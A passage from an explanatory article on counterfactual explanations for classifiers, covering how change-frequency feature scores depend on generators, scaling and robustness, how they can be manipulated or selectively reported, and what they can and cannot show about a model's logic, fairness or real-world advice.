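A KD-tree search needs a harder test, using an unshuffled copy of income. Real people who differ in income also differ in the copy, so the copy changes whenever income does. The two features therefore get identical scores, even though the model never receives the copy.

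In the DiCE guide's accidental example, the random generator gave scores of about 0.2 to features the model ignores. With the same settings, a score of 0.2 for a real feature would be weak evidence that the model uses it.

The rate of irrelevant changes differs between features, depending on their range, number of categories and correlations, so subtracting the extra column's score from all the others is not a reliable correction. It is better to lower the diversity weight, switch generators or remove the unnecessary changes directly.

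### Restoring each changed feature

The analyst can remove unnecessary changes by applying BoCSoR's restoration step to every counterfactual and counting a change only if undoing it brings back the original class. For ten counterfactuals with three changes each, this takes only 30 extra predictions.

If a feature's score falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the feature didn't need to change in most of the counterfactuals that changed it. The original score then mainly reflects the generator, and the analyst should use the lower one.

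If two changes can replace each other, such as a higher income and larger savings, neither counts, as with BoCSoR. To avoid this, the analyst can restore the features in a random order and keep each restoration that doesn't bring back the original class. Whichever of the two features comes first is restored, and the other change then has to stay. Over many random orders, each gets a score of 0.5.

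Even after this step, the score depends on which counterfactuals the search found. Restoring features can show that a particular counterfactual needed its change in income, but not that the search missed five others in which savings changed.

### Unrealistic inputs and correlated features

A generator may reverse a decision by creating an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The model really does assign the new class to this applicant, but it learned nothing about such people from its training data, and how it classifies them may not matter to anyone. Laugel and colleagues note that minimising distance alone can produce counterfactuals outside the distribution of the data. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that some DiCE counterfactuals fall outside it. On credit-card data with a logistic regression, DiCE's counterfactuals were an average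 of 35.3 from the original input, while the paper's own method, StEP, reached the other class by a path 7.2 long.

One check measures the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real record of the desired class, and the distance from that record to its own nearest neighbour in the class. If the first distance is larger, the counterfactual counts as an outlier. The analyst can then recalculate the scores without the outliers. If a feature's score falls a lot, the original score came largely from inputs unlike any in the data. Both versions are worth reporting, because removing outliers is also a way of choosing counterfactuals.

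Avoiding outliers can make the problem of correlated features worse, because a realistic applicant with a higher income usually also pays more tax. If the generator changes both features, restoring them to their original values one at a time shows which change was needed to alter the prediction, although the restored applicant may be unrealistic. If some counterfactuals change only income and others change only tax, the importance score is split between the two features.

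Suppose income and tax paid each have a score of 0.3. At least one of them changes in 60% of the counterfactuals if they never change together, but in only 30% if they always do. The analyst can distinguish these cases by computing a group score, the fraction of counterfactuals in which at least one of the two features changes. The group score is usually the better summary when the features measure nearly the same thing.

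### Scaling and encoding

Hinns and colleagues give an example of how scaling can decide which counterfactual is best. A lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One counterfactual raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income by €1,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age.

The first changes fewer features. But when all numerical features are rescaled from 0 to 1, the second is slightly closer, with a Euclidean distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. A score based on the best counterfactual would therefore include gender under one measure and leave it out under the other. Hinns and colleagues point out that this scaling favours changes to continuous features. Any change of category adds a full unit, and a numerical feature has to move across its whole range to add as much.

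Extreme values distort this scaling, as they do FLEX's threshold. One very high income in the data would make every other change in income look small, so the search would select such changes more often and income's change frequency would rise. The analyst can test for this by rerunning the search with distances based on median absolute deviations.

Encoding categorical features can also change what the score counts. If the analyst gives each category its own column before running the generator, the generator may treat the columns as separate features. Changing a loan's purpose from a car to furniture then counts as two changes, and some counterfactuals may give the loan two purposes or none. The analyst should merge the columns back into one feature before counting changes.

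### Small changes to the input

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of robustness: to small changes in the input, to following the counterfactual's advice imperfectly, to the choice among several models, and to later changes in the model. The second mainly concerns people who follow the advice, but the other three can also affect feature scores.

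To test the first kind, the analyst shifts the factual slightly, for example by half a year of age, and repeats the search. The scores should change no more than they do between seeds. If they change more, the input may be near a place where the model's behaviour changes, or the search may be getting stuck. Gradient descent can stop at a *local minimum*, a point from which every small step increases the loss, even if a much better counterfactual exists elsewhere. Trying a generator that doesn't use gradients helps identify the cause. Averaging the scores over several slightly shifted inputs makes them more stable.

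Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that someone can build a model to exploit this weakness. They trained neural networks so that searches from the original inputs found equally distant counterfactuals for two groups of people, but a small shift in the input led the search to a much closer counterfactual for one group. An auditor who tested only the original inputs would think the model treated both groups alike, while its owner could offer one group an easier way to change the model's decision.

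The tests used German credit records and data about violent crime in US communities. On the crime data, the shift reduced the average distance from 35.3 to 1.8 for the 2017 search and from 42.6 to 9.6 for DiCE. These two networks were almost as accurate as an ordinary one, at 80.9% and 81.1% compared with 81.2%. On the credit data, the shift cut the distances by about half.

Slack and colleagues measured distances, not feature scores, so their experiment didn't test whether a dishonest owner could manipulate a change frequency in a similar way. An owner probably could, because two counterfactuals at such different distances could easily change different features. Checking for outliers would not have helped much to detect the manipulation, because the counterfactuals from the manipulated models were only slightly less realistic than those from ordinary ones.

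Adding random noise to the starting point of the 2017 search was the most effective defence. With the noise, the shift reduced the distance by a factor of only 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Letting the search change fewer features also worked, but it does not suit an analyst who wants a score for every feature.

### Retraining the model

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether counterfactuals stay valid when the model changes. For each neural network, they generated the counterfactuals once and tested them on 200 altered versions of the network. These covered eight kinds of change, such as new random starting weights, resampled training data and a different architecture. On average, 52% to 68% of the counterfactuals from the 2017 search stayed valid, depending on the dataset. Even the most disruptive kind of change, retraining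 on resampled data, changed only 4.9% of the networks' test predictions. Counterfactuals from this search tend to lie just past the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can invalidate many of them.

That does not necessarily make feature scores unstable. If the applicant needed £15,000 more income before retraining and needs £16,000 more afterwards, the old counterfactual fails, but the new one still counts towards income's score. The scores have to be recalculated for each new model.

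*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports such a test. For each of several online courses, it compares counterfactual-based scores for 100 students across five neural networks that differ only in their random seed. The scores varied widely between networks but much less between five seeds of the explanation method. For two courses, the method's seed made almost no difference.

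Hinns and colleagues found the opposite for a random forest, where the generator's seed mattered more. They measured the average number of features changed, a number that can stay the same even when the model relies on different features. The studies also used different models and methods, so an analyst should test both kinds of seed.

Variation in scores between retrained models is not an error if the score is meant to describe one particular model. If a lender is making a claim about its training procedure or about what predicts default in general, it should average the scores over several retrained models and report how much they vary.

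Switching to a more robust generator itself changes the scores. On the FICO credit data, counterfactuals from the strictest version of the RobX method stayed valid for nearly all the altered networks, but they were about three times as far from the original input as those of the 2017 search. RobX moves candidates towards real training records, so it probably also changes more features, although Kostrzewa and Zięba did not measure this.

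### Selective reporting

A dishonest provider can run the generator many times and show only the counterfactuals it likes, without manipulating the model. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that ran DiCE's random generator with ten seeds and avoided counterfactuals that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The provider claimed to have chosen those with the fewest changes. Its choices for the first ten people were consistent with this claim, but for eight of the first 100, an auditor who had all the candidates could have found a counterfactual with fewer changes.

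A change frequency calculated from the provider's selection would give sex a score of zero, even if the model relied on it. The usual quality measures may not reveal the omission. In 25 of 100 comparisons, searches that could not change sensitive features returned counterfactuals with fewer changes than unrestricted searches did.

Repeating the provider's published run only confirms that it could have produced those results. An auditor with access to the model should generate a new set of counterfactuals, using seeds and settings fixed in advance. Hinns and colleagues also recommend that providers disclose the amount of computation, preferably as a number of model evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different computers.

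### What to report with a score

- The version of the model, the inputs and the direction of the class change.
- The generator and its version, distance measure, scaling, encoding, diversity weight, fixed features, seeds and computation limit.
- The number of counterfactuals requested, the number of valid and distinct ones found, and the number of inputs with incomplete or empty sets.
- The variation in each score between seeds, and the scores for other set sizes and at least one other generator.
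- The score of a feature that the model ignores.
- Each score before and after removing unnecessary changes.
- The share of outliers among the counterfactuals, and group scores for strongly correlated features.
- The variation between retrained models, if the claim is about more than one model.

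## Which conclusions about the model's decision logic follow

It is reasonable to conclude that the model uses a feature if the feature's score is stable across seeds and generators, the ignored column scored close to zero, and the analyst has reduced every counterfactual to the changes it needed. For example, if a reduced counterfactual includes a higher income, restoring the old income brings back the original class. The analyst then has two inputs that differ only in income and that the model classifies differently. One such pair proves that the model uses income, even if income's score is as low as 0.05.

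The proof applies only to the two inputs compared. If the counterfactual also cleared the applicant's debt, it shows that income matters for a similar applicant with no debt. It shows that income matters at her actual values only if income was the only change.

A feature with a higher score does not necessarily have more weight in the model. In the opening loan example, all three features scored 0.5, although income had twice the weight of the others per median absolute deviation. A score of 0.6 for income also does not mean that changing income alone could reverse 60% of refusals, because some of the counterfactuals that change income may need other changes too, and several may belong to the same applicant. An auditor can find that percentage by counting the applicants for whom changing income alone is enough.

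A change that works for one person may also fail for another. Amgoud and Cooper call an explanation *credulous* if it changes the decision for the given input but not necessarily for others, and they show that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce this kind. In their example, a classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema and one who likes skiing to the mountains. On a mild day, it sends the skier to the cinema too. The counterfactual "if she had liked skiing, she would have been sent to the mountains" is therefore correct for the reader on the freezing day, but the classifier does not send skiers to the mountains in all weather.

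### Features that work together

Scores for single features do not show how the features combine. Suppose a lender checks whether an applicant has a job ($x_1$), savings ($x_2$), a guarantor ($x_3$) and collateral ($x_4$), and approves someone who has all four. The lender might be using either of these rules:

- Rule A: ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_3$ or $x_4$)
- Rule B: ($x_1$ or $x_3$) and ($x_2$ or $x_4$)

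Under rule A, the smallest changes that reverse the approval are losing both the job and the savings, or losing both the guarantor and the collateral. Under rule B, they are losing both the job and the guarantor, or losing both the savings and the collateral. If the set contains each of these counterfactuals once, every feature scores 0.5 under both rules.

Other common scores do not distinguish the two rules either. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 under both rules when the baseline is an applicant who has none of the four. Changing a single feature never reverses the decision under either rule, so every feature scores zero on a direct test of necessity. But if the applicant lost both her job and her savings, the lender would refuse her under rule A and still approve her under rule B.

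A table of joint changes does separate them. It gives the share of counterfactuals in which both features of a pair change:

| Pair | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guarantor and collateral | 0.5 | 0 |
| Job and guarantor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Savings and collateral | 0 | 0.5 |
| Job and collateral | 0 | 0 |
| Savings and guarantor | 0 | 0 |

Pairs are enough here because each counterfactual changes exactly two features. When counterfactuals change more features, even a table of pairs can be ambiguous. Suppose there are six features, and the smallest changes under one rule are {1,2,3}, {1,5,6}, {2,4,6} and {3,4,5}. Under another rule they are {1,2,6}, {1,3,5}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. Both lists contain the same twelve pairs, once each. It is therefore safer to list the complete sets of changed features and how often each occurred.

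Such a list needs more counterfactuals than scores for single features do. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and ten counterfactuals provide little information about most of them. For numerical features, the list also depends on the sizes of the changes. If a counterfactual raises income by £5,000 and clears the debt, and neither change is enough alone, raising income by £15,000 might still have been enough without clearing the debt.

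### What a count can show that Shapley values miss

Scores for individual features don't preserve the combinations of features, but they can still distinguish rules that Shapley values do not, such as the three rules of Fernández-Loría and colleagues. The reason is clearest with two features, an input of (1,1) and a baseline of (0,0). One rule approves when $x_1$ *and* $x_2$ are 1, and the other when $x_1$ *or* $x_2$ is 1.

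Adding $x_1$ to the baseline changes the decision under the "and" rule only if $x_2$ has already been added, and under the "or" rule only if it has not. Each condition holds in one of the two possible orders, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5 under both rules.

| Rule | Shapley values | Smallest changes that reverse the decision | Change frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | $x_1$ alone, or $x_2$ alone | 0.5, 0.5 |
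| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | 1, 1 |

The change frequencies add up to the average number of features changed, which is 1 for the "and" rule and 2 for the "or" rule. They therefore show that an approval can remain valid after the loss of one feature under the "or" rule but not under the "and" rule.

The scores distinguish the two rules only if the counterfactuals make the smallest changes possible. A generator that always changed both features would give each a score of 1 under the "and" rule too. Dividing each counterfactual's credit among the features it changes also removes the difference, because both features then score 0.5 under either rule. That division is one of the steps that make a count equal to the modified SHAP score, so an analyst who wants to know how many features must change to alter a decision should keep the undivided count as well.

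### Direction and size

Suppose one lender refuses anyone with fewer than two credit cards, and another refuses anyone with more than six. Both approve an applicant who has four. If every counterfactual for this applicant changes only the number of cards, that feature scores 1 for both lenders, so the score doesn't show whether a lender refuses people for having too few cards or too many.

The analyst should report how often each feature rises and how often it falls, because positive and negative changes can cancel out in an average. A third lender might refuse people with very few or very many cards. If half the counterfactuals raise the number of cards by three and the other half lower it by three, the average change is zero, even though the number of cards decides every case.

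For categorical features, the equivalent is a table of old and new values. Keshtmand and colleagues give a shorter version with only the share of each feature's most common value, so changes can cancel out if some counterfactuals move into that category and others move out. Among their five accidents with experienced drivers, the share of the most common cause, failing to keep a distance, fell only from 40% to 36%. With ten counterfactuals for each accident, the feature's change frequency could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.

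The table should have a separate column for the typical size of a feature's change, in the feature's own units, because a count of how often the feature changes doesn't show how large the changes are. If one applicant is £500 short of the required income and another is £50,000 short, income can score 1 for both. The column should not combine size with frequency, as FLEX's magnitude score does.

### Features that the search may not change

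A feature that the search holds fixed always scores zero, so it should be recorded as "not tested". Keshtmand and colleagues fixed the driver's age and sex and left both out of their table of scores. Nobody can tell from the other nine scores whether their random forest relies on the driver's sex.

Fixing a feature can also remove people from the results. Amgoud and Cooper point out that some inputs have no counterfactual once a method may change only certain features. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them solely because they are under 25, and the auditor fixes age because nobody can change it. The search finds no counterfactuals for those 20, so the pooled scores describe only the other 80. Age gets a score of zero, and the analysis leaves out the applicants for whom it mattered most. The auditor can detect this by counting the people without counterfactuals, with and without the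 restriction.

### Auditing for a protected attribute

An auditor may want to know whether a model uses race, sex or another attribute that the law protects. The 2020 DiCE paper contains a useful example from the COMPAS data. A network predicted that a woman over 45 would reoffend. The data recorded her as African-American, with ten prior offences and a felony charge. DiCE returned four counterfactuals:

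| Counterfactual | Prior offences | Charge | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | Caucasian | |
| 2 | 0 | | | male |
| 3 | 0 | | Hispanic | |
| 4 | 9 | misdemeanour | | |
| **Change frequency** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Prior offences have the highest score, but the first counterfactual matters most to the auditor because changing only the woman's race changes the network's prediction. Mothilal and colleagues write that such examples raise questions about potential racial bias. The counterfactual proves the narrower claim that the network's prediction for this woman depends on her recorded race.

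The third counterfactual is weaker evidence because it also removes all ten prior offences, which might have been enough to change the prediction. The auditor can settle this with one more prediction, for a woman with no prior offences and the original race. If the network still predicts that she will reoffend, race made the difference there too.

Holding race fixed would make sense when advising a defendant. In an audit, it would remove the first and third counterfactuals and give race a score of zero.

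The proof covers only one person, so it does not show how many others the network treats this way or whether a different race would always help them. The model's dependence on an attribute also does not settle whether it is unfair or unlawful. Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2021) note that the demographic features that ranked highly in their hospital model could be valid signals in health care.

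The auditor can find out how common the dependence is without a generator by switching the attribute for each person, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how many decisions change. An attribute with four categories requires three extra predictions per person. If none of 300 randomly chosen applicants gets a different decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all applicants would get one.

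A low change frequency gives no such assurance, since the search may have found easier changes. Even the switching test can miss unequal treatment. Suppose the lender in the opening example secretly adds five points for men. The refused applicant has 30 points and needs 45. Switching her sex would raise her score only to 35, so she would still be refused. A search for the nearest counterfactual would also leave her sex unchanged, because raising her income by £15,000 adds 1.5 to the distance under the first scaling, while changing her sex and raising her income by £10,000 adds 2, if a changed category counts as 1.

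But a man with the same record would need only £10,000 more. The auditor can detect this by running the search twice, once with sex fixed as male and once as female, and comparing the required changes. If the model returns a numerical score, comparing 30 with 35 is simpler.

None of these tests helps if the model never receives the attribute. A lender's model without a column for sex could still penalise part-time work, which might affect women more. Counterfactuals for this model cannot change sex, so its absence from the scores is uninformative. The auditor would have to compare outcomes between groups, or use a causal diagram as LEWIS does.

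### From the model to the world

Every claim so far has been about what a model does with its inputs. Wachter and colleagues stated that counterfactual statements describe only a system's "beliefs", which need not reflect reality, and that making them requires no causal knowledge. In causal inference, *counterfactual* refers instead to what would have happened to people under a different treatment. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) compares the two uses and lists differences in purpose, assumptions, the quantity estimated and the object modified.

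A feature's importance to the model is easily confused with its effect in the real world. In another example from the 2020 DiCE paper, a network trained on 1994 census data predicted a low income for a single 22-year-old woman who worked in services. Three of her four counterfactuals changed her marital status to married, so marital status scored 0.75. Mothilal and colleagues attribute this to a correlation in the data between being married and having a higher income. The score is good evidence that the network uses marital status, but not that getting married would raise her income.

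Keshtmand and colleagues came close to making this kind of inference in 2025. They suggested overconfidence as a possible reason for their surprising result about experienced drivers, and to prevent complacency they proposed retesting drivers several years after they get their licence. They added that firm conclusions would need further work with experts. This caution is warranted because their counterfactuals show what a random forest predicts, and the forest misclassified one in six test accidents. Even if the forest had learned a real effect of experience on severity, anyone designing a retest would also need to know whether experienced drivers have fewer accidents, and the data cannot show this because they contain only accidents.

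The loan study also concludes that the credit score is the most critical factor in allocating the loans. The change frequencies support this for the random forest, and the forest's high accuracy suggests that the credit score is also a good predictor of the recorded decisions. But a different procedure could have produced the same decisions, such as one that used missed payments directly, if missed payments were what lowered the credit scores.

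### From the model to advice

An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know how her actions would affect her features. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of $225,000, but hers is $200,000. The two simplest counterfactuals raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000.

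Suppose she saves 30% of her salary. A $10,000 raise, to $85,000, would then also add $3,000 to her balance, and together these changes would bring her to $225,000. The raise in the counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

The change frequencies are no better as advice. She has to do only one thing, get the smaller raise, which affects both salary and balance. With the two simple counterfactuals, salary and balance score 0.5 each, which makes them look like separate options. If the set instead contained the outcome of the smaller raise, both would score 1, as if she had to do two things.

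The opposite error is also possible. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers choosing where to place a rice paddy. A counterfactual might recommend higher ground with everything else unchanged, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the model might predict the same poor yield after the move. In general, acting on a counterfactual produces exactly the feature values it describes only if the features a person changes do not influence any others. Otherwise, the person would have to hold the others in place, which may be difficult or impossible.

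Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma assume that any feature can change without affecting the rest, and leave causal dependence between features to later work. This assumption is harmless for claims about the model, because an analyst can enter any combination of values, but it matters when someone acts on the result.

Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input, and using a causal model to work out each action's consequences. Calculating these consequences exactly requires knowing the equations that link the features and assuming that no hidden factor influences several of them at once. Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022), in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, object that these assumptions are too strong for complex settings, where the causal structure is ambiguous. Their method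 learns from data how features vary together and uses this to account for the side effects of a change. This requires less prior knowledge, but features that vary together do not always change together when someone acts. For example, people with higher incomes may own larger houses, but getting a raise does not change the size of a person's house.

Feature frequencies also don't account for how long a change takes or how soon the applicant needs credit. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could get credit with $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he would do better to wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, income is the right feature to mention. Each feature has a frequency of 0.5 in both situations.

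Counterfactual explanations also make hidden assumptions about what happens after a loan applicant acts on them. They assume that a change affects only the loan decision, although it may hurt him elsewhere in his life. They also assume that the model is monotonic. If a counterfactual recommends earning $5,000 more and he earns $10,000 more, he will expect approval, but some models would refuse him again. Finally, they assume that the model stays the same until he reapplies. A lender that replaces its model every few months could state how long it will honour the advice.
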